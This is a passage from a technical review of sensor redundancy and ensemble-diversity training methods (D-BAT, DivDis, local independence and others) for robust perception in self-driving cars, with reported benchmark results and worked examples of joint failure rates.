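Most robustness tests cover fused detectors, whose results can understate or overstate how well separate channels would perform. Lidar loss is the clearest case of understatement. When Zhang and colleagues removed all lidar data, seven fused detectors with no special protection against sensor loss fell to an mAP of 0.0% or 0.1%, although their cameras still worked. A camera detector that never used lidar scored 32.6% on the same recordings, so a separate camera channel would have kept working.

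In a fused network, a bad signal from one sensor can also spoil a good signal from another. At the second-highest severity of snow, the lidar detector alone scored 11.9%, while six of those fused detectors scored between 6.4% and 7.6%. Park and colleagues saw the same effect in real weather. When they added a camera to L4DR and retrained the whole network, its score in the sequences with covered images fell from 59.0% to 55.6%, and the score for 3D-LRF fell from 38.8% to 25.4%. Separate channels cannot interfere with each other in this way, but a car that accepts reports from either channel would still react to the camera channel's false alarms.

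The fog results could lead to the opposite error. The fused detector scored 50.0%, far above the separate camera and lidar detectors, perhaps because it could combine weak evidence from both. A developer who used that score to predict how two separate channels would perform would overestimate them.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage from a lost sensor by training fused networks with one sensor missing part of the time and giving them a path for camera data that does not depend on lidar. With these changes, BEVFusion-MIT scored 32.8% without lidar, about the same as the separate camera detector. But the network still has one final stage for both sensors, so a fault there would affect all its output.

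### How rare conditions add up

None of these weather tests measures how often channels miss the same object before and after the weather changes. This rate matters even if bad weather is rare. Suppose two channels each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs in clear weather and on 30% of inputs in heavy snow, with independent failures within each kind of weather. A test in clear weather would correctly find a ρ of 0 and one joint failure per million inputs.

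If 1% of the inputs come from heavy snow, the joint failure rate over all driving is about 1 in 1,100, which is 900 times as high, and ρ is 0.22. Almost all the joint failures happen in the snow, so making the networks more diverse in clear weather would hardly change the total. Developers would do better to measure the joint failure rate separately in each condition and weight each rate by how often the car drives in that condition. If the rate in snow is unacceptable, they can make the channels work better there or keep the car off the road when it snows.

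## Can networks be trained to disagree on unfamiliar inputs?

Developers can train networks to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. This has brought large gains in experiments where ordinary networks all rely on one misleading cue. Under natural changes in conditions, the gains range from large to none and depend heavily on which unfamiliar images the developer uses.

Suppose every pedestrian in the training images is on a zebra crossing, and none of the images without pedestrians shows a crossing. A network can label all these images correctly by detecting either people or stripes. Stripes are easier to learn, so two separately trained networks will probably both learn them. Both will then miss a pedestrian who crosses elsewhere, however well they did in testing.

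The MNIST-CIFAR images show how strong this effect can be. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and in the training data a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck. As *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* recounts, Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that networks trained on these images ignored the photographs entirely. Neither larger networks nor ensembles changed this.

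Negative correlation learning (NCL) rewards networks for giving different answers on the training images. This cannot separate the cues, because both cues lead to the same answers there, and the networks can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, tried NCL on pairs of small networks that classified points in a plane. With a weak reward, both networks learned the same boundary between the classes. With a strong reward (λ of 2 or more), one of them ended up guessing. A carefully chosen value in between moved the boundaries apart among the training points but hardly changed them elsewhere. On hospital records, a strong reward produced one network that always predicted death and another that never did.

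### Making networks respond to different inputs

Ross and colleagues propose comparing the networks' gradients instead of their answers. Here, a gradient lists how much a network's output changes when each input changes slightly. Imagine that one input measures stripes and another measures how human an outline looks. A network f with gradient (3, 0) responds only to stripes, and a network g with gradient (0, 2) responds only to outlines. A small step of size ε along g's gradient changes f's output by about ε∇f·∇g, which is zero here because the gradients are at right angles. Ross and colleagues call such networks locally independent, and train for this with the loss:

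sum of the networks' cross-entropies + λ × sum over pairs of the average cos² of the angle between their gradients

The cos² term is 1 if the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. If g responded equally to stripes and outlines, the angle would be 45 degrees and the term would be 0.5. Where the data contain two good cues, the networks can keep this loss low without becoming less accurate, and the developer needs no unfamiliar examples.

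In the main experiment, Ross and colleagues trained small networks on the half of each dataset closest to its average and tested them on examples from the other half. AUC measures how well the combined prediction ranks positive examples above negative ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | AUC, ordinary ensemble | AUC, local independence | Mean ρ, ordinary | Mean ρ, local independence |
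|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The error correlation ρ fell sharply on all five datasets, but predictions improved substantially on only two. The researchers also chose the settings for every method using labelled examples from the distant half. A developer would not have such examples for conditions the system has not yet encountered.

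Local independence also had a larger effect when there was less training data. When the networks learned to predict hospital deaths from 1,000 records, it raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 and lowered ρ from 0.8 to 0.1. With over a million records, the AUC was 0.750 with or without it, and ρ fell only from 0.9 to 0.8. Ross and colleagues suggest that small or selective datasets leave more room for different predictions.

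Images are a harder case because two networks could respond to different pixels of the same stripes. Their gradients would then be orthogonal, even though both networks rely on the same cue.

### Disagreeing on unlabelled images

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use unlabelled images from outside the training conditions. Their method, D-BAT, first trains one network in the ordinary way. It then trains a second with the loss:

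cross-entropy on the training images + α × agreement on the outside images

If the networks give probabilities a and b that a pedestrian is present, the agreement on an image is:

−log(a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b)

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random according to its own probability. If a is 0.9, the agreement term is 1.71 when b is also 0.9, but only 0.20 when b is 0.1.

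In the zebra-crossing example, the two parts of the loss together determine what the second network learns.

| Image | Label available? | First network (stripes) | Answer that minimises the second network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and a person | Yes | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Neither | Yes | No pedestrian | No pedestrian |
| Stripes only | No | Pedestrian | No pedestrian |
| Person only | No | No pedestrian | Pedestrian |

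The last column is correct in every row, even though nobody labelled the images where the cues conflict. Pagliardini and colleagues proved this for two yes-or-no cues that predict the training labels equally well.

The proof requires outside images in which the cues appear in different combinations. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT can fail if the outside images are easy to tell from the training images. For example, if all the training images show daylight and all the outside images show night, the second network could follow the stripes by day and give the opposite answer at night. This would minimise the loss even though the network could not detect people.

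*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method meant to avoid rewarding opposite answers. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head learns the training labels, while another term in the loss reduces the mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled images from the new conditions. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. If two heads each answer "pedestrian" on half of the images, mutual information is highest when they always agree or always disagree, and zero when they agree on half. An optional third term keeps a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image.

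Somebody then labels a few of the images (16 by default) on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right. The heads are not redundant channels because they share the rest of the network, but a developer could apply the same loss to separate networks. D-BAT already trains separate networks.

### Planted cues and natural shifts

The largest gains come from tests where researchers planted the misleading cue. The table gives the accuracy of the better of D-BAT's two networks. The outside images came either from the test conditions or from elsewhere.

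| Test | Planted cue | Ordinary network | D-BAT, images from test conditions | D-BAT, other outside images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% (five digits only) |
| Digit beside clothing | Digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit beside car or truck | Digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 86.0% | 88.7% | Not tested |
| Office-Home | None | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
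| Camelyon17 | None | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds, although Pagliardini and colleagues count it as a natural dataset. The last two rows are better evidence about natural shifts. In Office-Home, the networks learned to recognise household objects from product photographs and clip art, and D-BAT barely helped them recognise the same objects in everyday photographs. With the other outside images, the ordinary network also scored 51.7%. In Camelyon17, the networks were tested on detecting cancer in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training images, and D-BAT removed about two-thirds of the errors.

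The two Camelyon17 networks failed together on at most 6.9% of inputs, judging by the better network's accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues did not count joint failures for an ordinary pair, so the reduction is unknown.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Choosing the better of two ordinary networks gave 36.0%, so the gain did not come from selection alone. A related method that makes gradients orthogonal scored 33.4%.

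On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4%, and the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images reached 86.7%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while a method that gives extra weight to training errors scored 81.1%, when the developers could tune each method on labelled examples of every group.

### The choice of images and architecture

D-BAT and DivDis need different images from outside the labelled training set. Suppose there are 100 such unlabelled images, and the first network classifies them by stripes. If stripes are misleading in all 100, a correct second network disagrees with the first on every image, which D-BAT's loss rewards. If stripes are misleading in only 50, a correct second network disagrees on only those 50. DivDis's loss rewards this pattern, but D-BAT's loss still rewards disagreement on the other 50, where the first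 network is right.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved for a simple case that a method's performance depends on the unlabelled data, and saw the same pattern in images. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled images did not suit the method. As the misleading cue predicts the label more reliably in the unlabelled images, both methods approach guessing, because disagreement no longer separates a good network from a bad one.

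This is awkward for a developer of self-driving cars. Ordinary road footage may well show most pedestrians on crossings, so the shortcut would usually work on that footage too. The developer would have to gather unusual scenes, which is easier if they already know which cue is misleading.

Architecture also matters. Using the second-best architecture instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and an architecture's ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would do. The best architecture can also depend on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and built two sets of unlabelled images for D-BAT. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. With the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%.

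Benoit and colleagues found that training more networks did not make up for a poor choice of architecture. When they ran D-BAT with one architecture on the altered Waterbirds, its best network scored 57.1% on the worst group whether they trained two, three, four or five networks. They also proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. For 1,000 unlabelled images with yes-or-no answers, there can be 1,999 networks such that every pair disagrees on at least half of the images and none is right on more than half. The correct answers are one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, so the networks need something besides diversity to favour the correct set, such as a suitable architecture or good pretraining.

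### Methods without outside images

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, encourage disagreement on difficult training images instead. They weight the disagreement term for each image by the ensemble's loss on that image divided by the square of the batch's average loss. If four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the average is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 6.8, so the term acts mostly on the last image. Early in training, when all losses are high, the weights are smaller. To save computing time, the method compares only one random pair of members per batch. It also trains only the last two layers of a pretrained transformer, so its members are not redundant channels either.

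In the main experiment, ensembles of five networks were trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
| Single network | 44.7% |
| Ordinary ensemble with varied training settings | 46.5% |
| DivDis loss, ImageNet-R as outside images | 41.8% |
| D-BAT loss, ImageNet-R as outside images | 45.2% |
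| Scalable Ensemble Diversification | 48.7% |

At this scale, the DivDis and D-BAT losses did worse than the ordinary ensemble even though they used unlabelled images from the test set. The new method did better, but its advantage disappeared with a ResNet-18, where it and an ordinary ensemble both scored 20.8%. The advantage also came from averaging. When Rubinstein and colleagues scored only the best member of each ensemble, ordinary ensembles were at least as good as the specialised methods.

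*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tests a method meant to work without information about the new conditions. Yunis trained networks one after another on MNIST-CIFAR. After each round, he found the three strongest directions in every weight matrix and blocked later networks from using them. Swapping the digits made almost all the early networks' answers wrong, so those networks relied on the digits alone. Swapping the photographs gave later networks error rates above 70%, so they had learned the harder cue, but they also made more errors on ordinary test images.

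The method did not work for larger networks. Yunis used it to train ten on ImageNet, froze them, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined features for CIFAR-100. The classifier scored 30.4%, about the same as the 29.8% from ten ordinary networks. He suspects that the later networks had stored the same features in different directions. Directly penalising similar internal representations raised the score to 35.7%, which suggests that the networks had learned more varied features. However, fitting the classifier required labelled CIFAR-100 images, and the experiment did not measure how often the networks were wrong on the same inputs.

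Yunis trained groups of small language models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Nothing he tried made a clear difference to the loss.

| Training method | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 7.68 |
| Negative correlation learning, three versions | 7.66–7.69 |
| Penalty on similar representations, five versions | 7.69–7.72 |
| More weight on an earlier model's errors, two versions | 7.65–7.66 |
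| More weight on words an earlier model was unsure of, two versions | 7.65 |

These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Yunis found that the penalty made the models' representations differ while the gradients of their prediction loss stayed similar. Training had apparently reduced the penalty without changing the models' predictions much, somewhat as in learner collusion. He blames NCL's results on the models differing in trivial ways and being rewarded for disagreeing with correct predictions. A model may also learn much the same thing from the difficult words as from the full dataset. He thinks progress will require finding parts of the data that lead to different solutions, but does not know how to do this without tailoring the method to each task.

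### What redundant channels could gain

A second channel that relies on a weaker cue may fail more often in ordinary conditions. Whether it is still worth having depends on how often the easy cue is wrong. The rates in this example are hypothetical.

| | Both channels rely on stripes | One relies on stripes, one on people |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss, where stripes are a reliable cue | 0.6% | 0.8% |
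| Both miss, where stripes mislead | 88% | 9% |
| Both miss overall, if stripes mislead in 1% of cases | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The mixed pair is better overall if stripes mislead in more than about one case in 400. An ordinary test might contain too few such cases to show the benefit, so the developer could reject the more useful channel because it scored worse.

A car that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian does not need to choose between them, but training for disagreement could cause more false alarms. A system that reads road signs has to pick one answer, and DivDis usually selects a head using labels from the new conditions. Sixteen labels can be enough to distinguish a good head from a very poor one, but not enough to establish that joint failures are rare. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing without new labels by comparing maps of the image regions that each head relies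 on, but this requires knowing which regions should matter.

Disagreement may be more useful as a warning that conditions are unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, then showed them CIFAR-100 images, which belong to other classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave one class a probability above 90%, while D-BAT ensembles mostly kept their highest probability below 70%. D-BAT reduced accuracy on the familiar classes only slightly, from 92% to 91.2%.

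More recent methods also use disagreement this way. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) gives several heads different biases on unlabelled data, so that inconsistent answers reveal outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images and trains the heads to be correct on the clear images but differ on the blurred ones.

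An ensemble that detects unfamiliar inputs well can still be too inaccurate to serve as a set of redundant channels. The ensemble that Rubinstein and colleagues found best at detecting slightly corrupted images gave five different answers to almost every image, including ordinary ones. At least four of its five members were therefore wrong on almost every image, and the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 1%.
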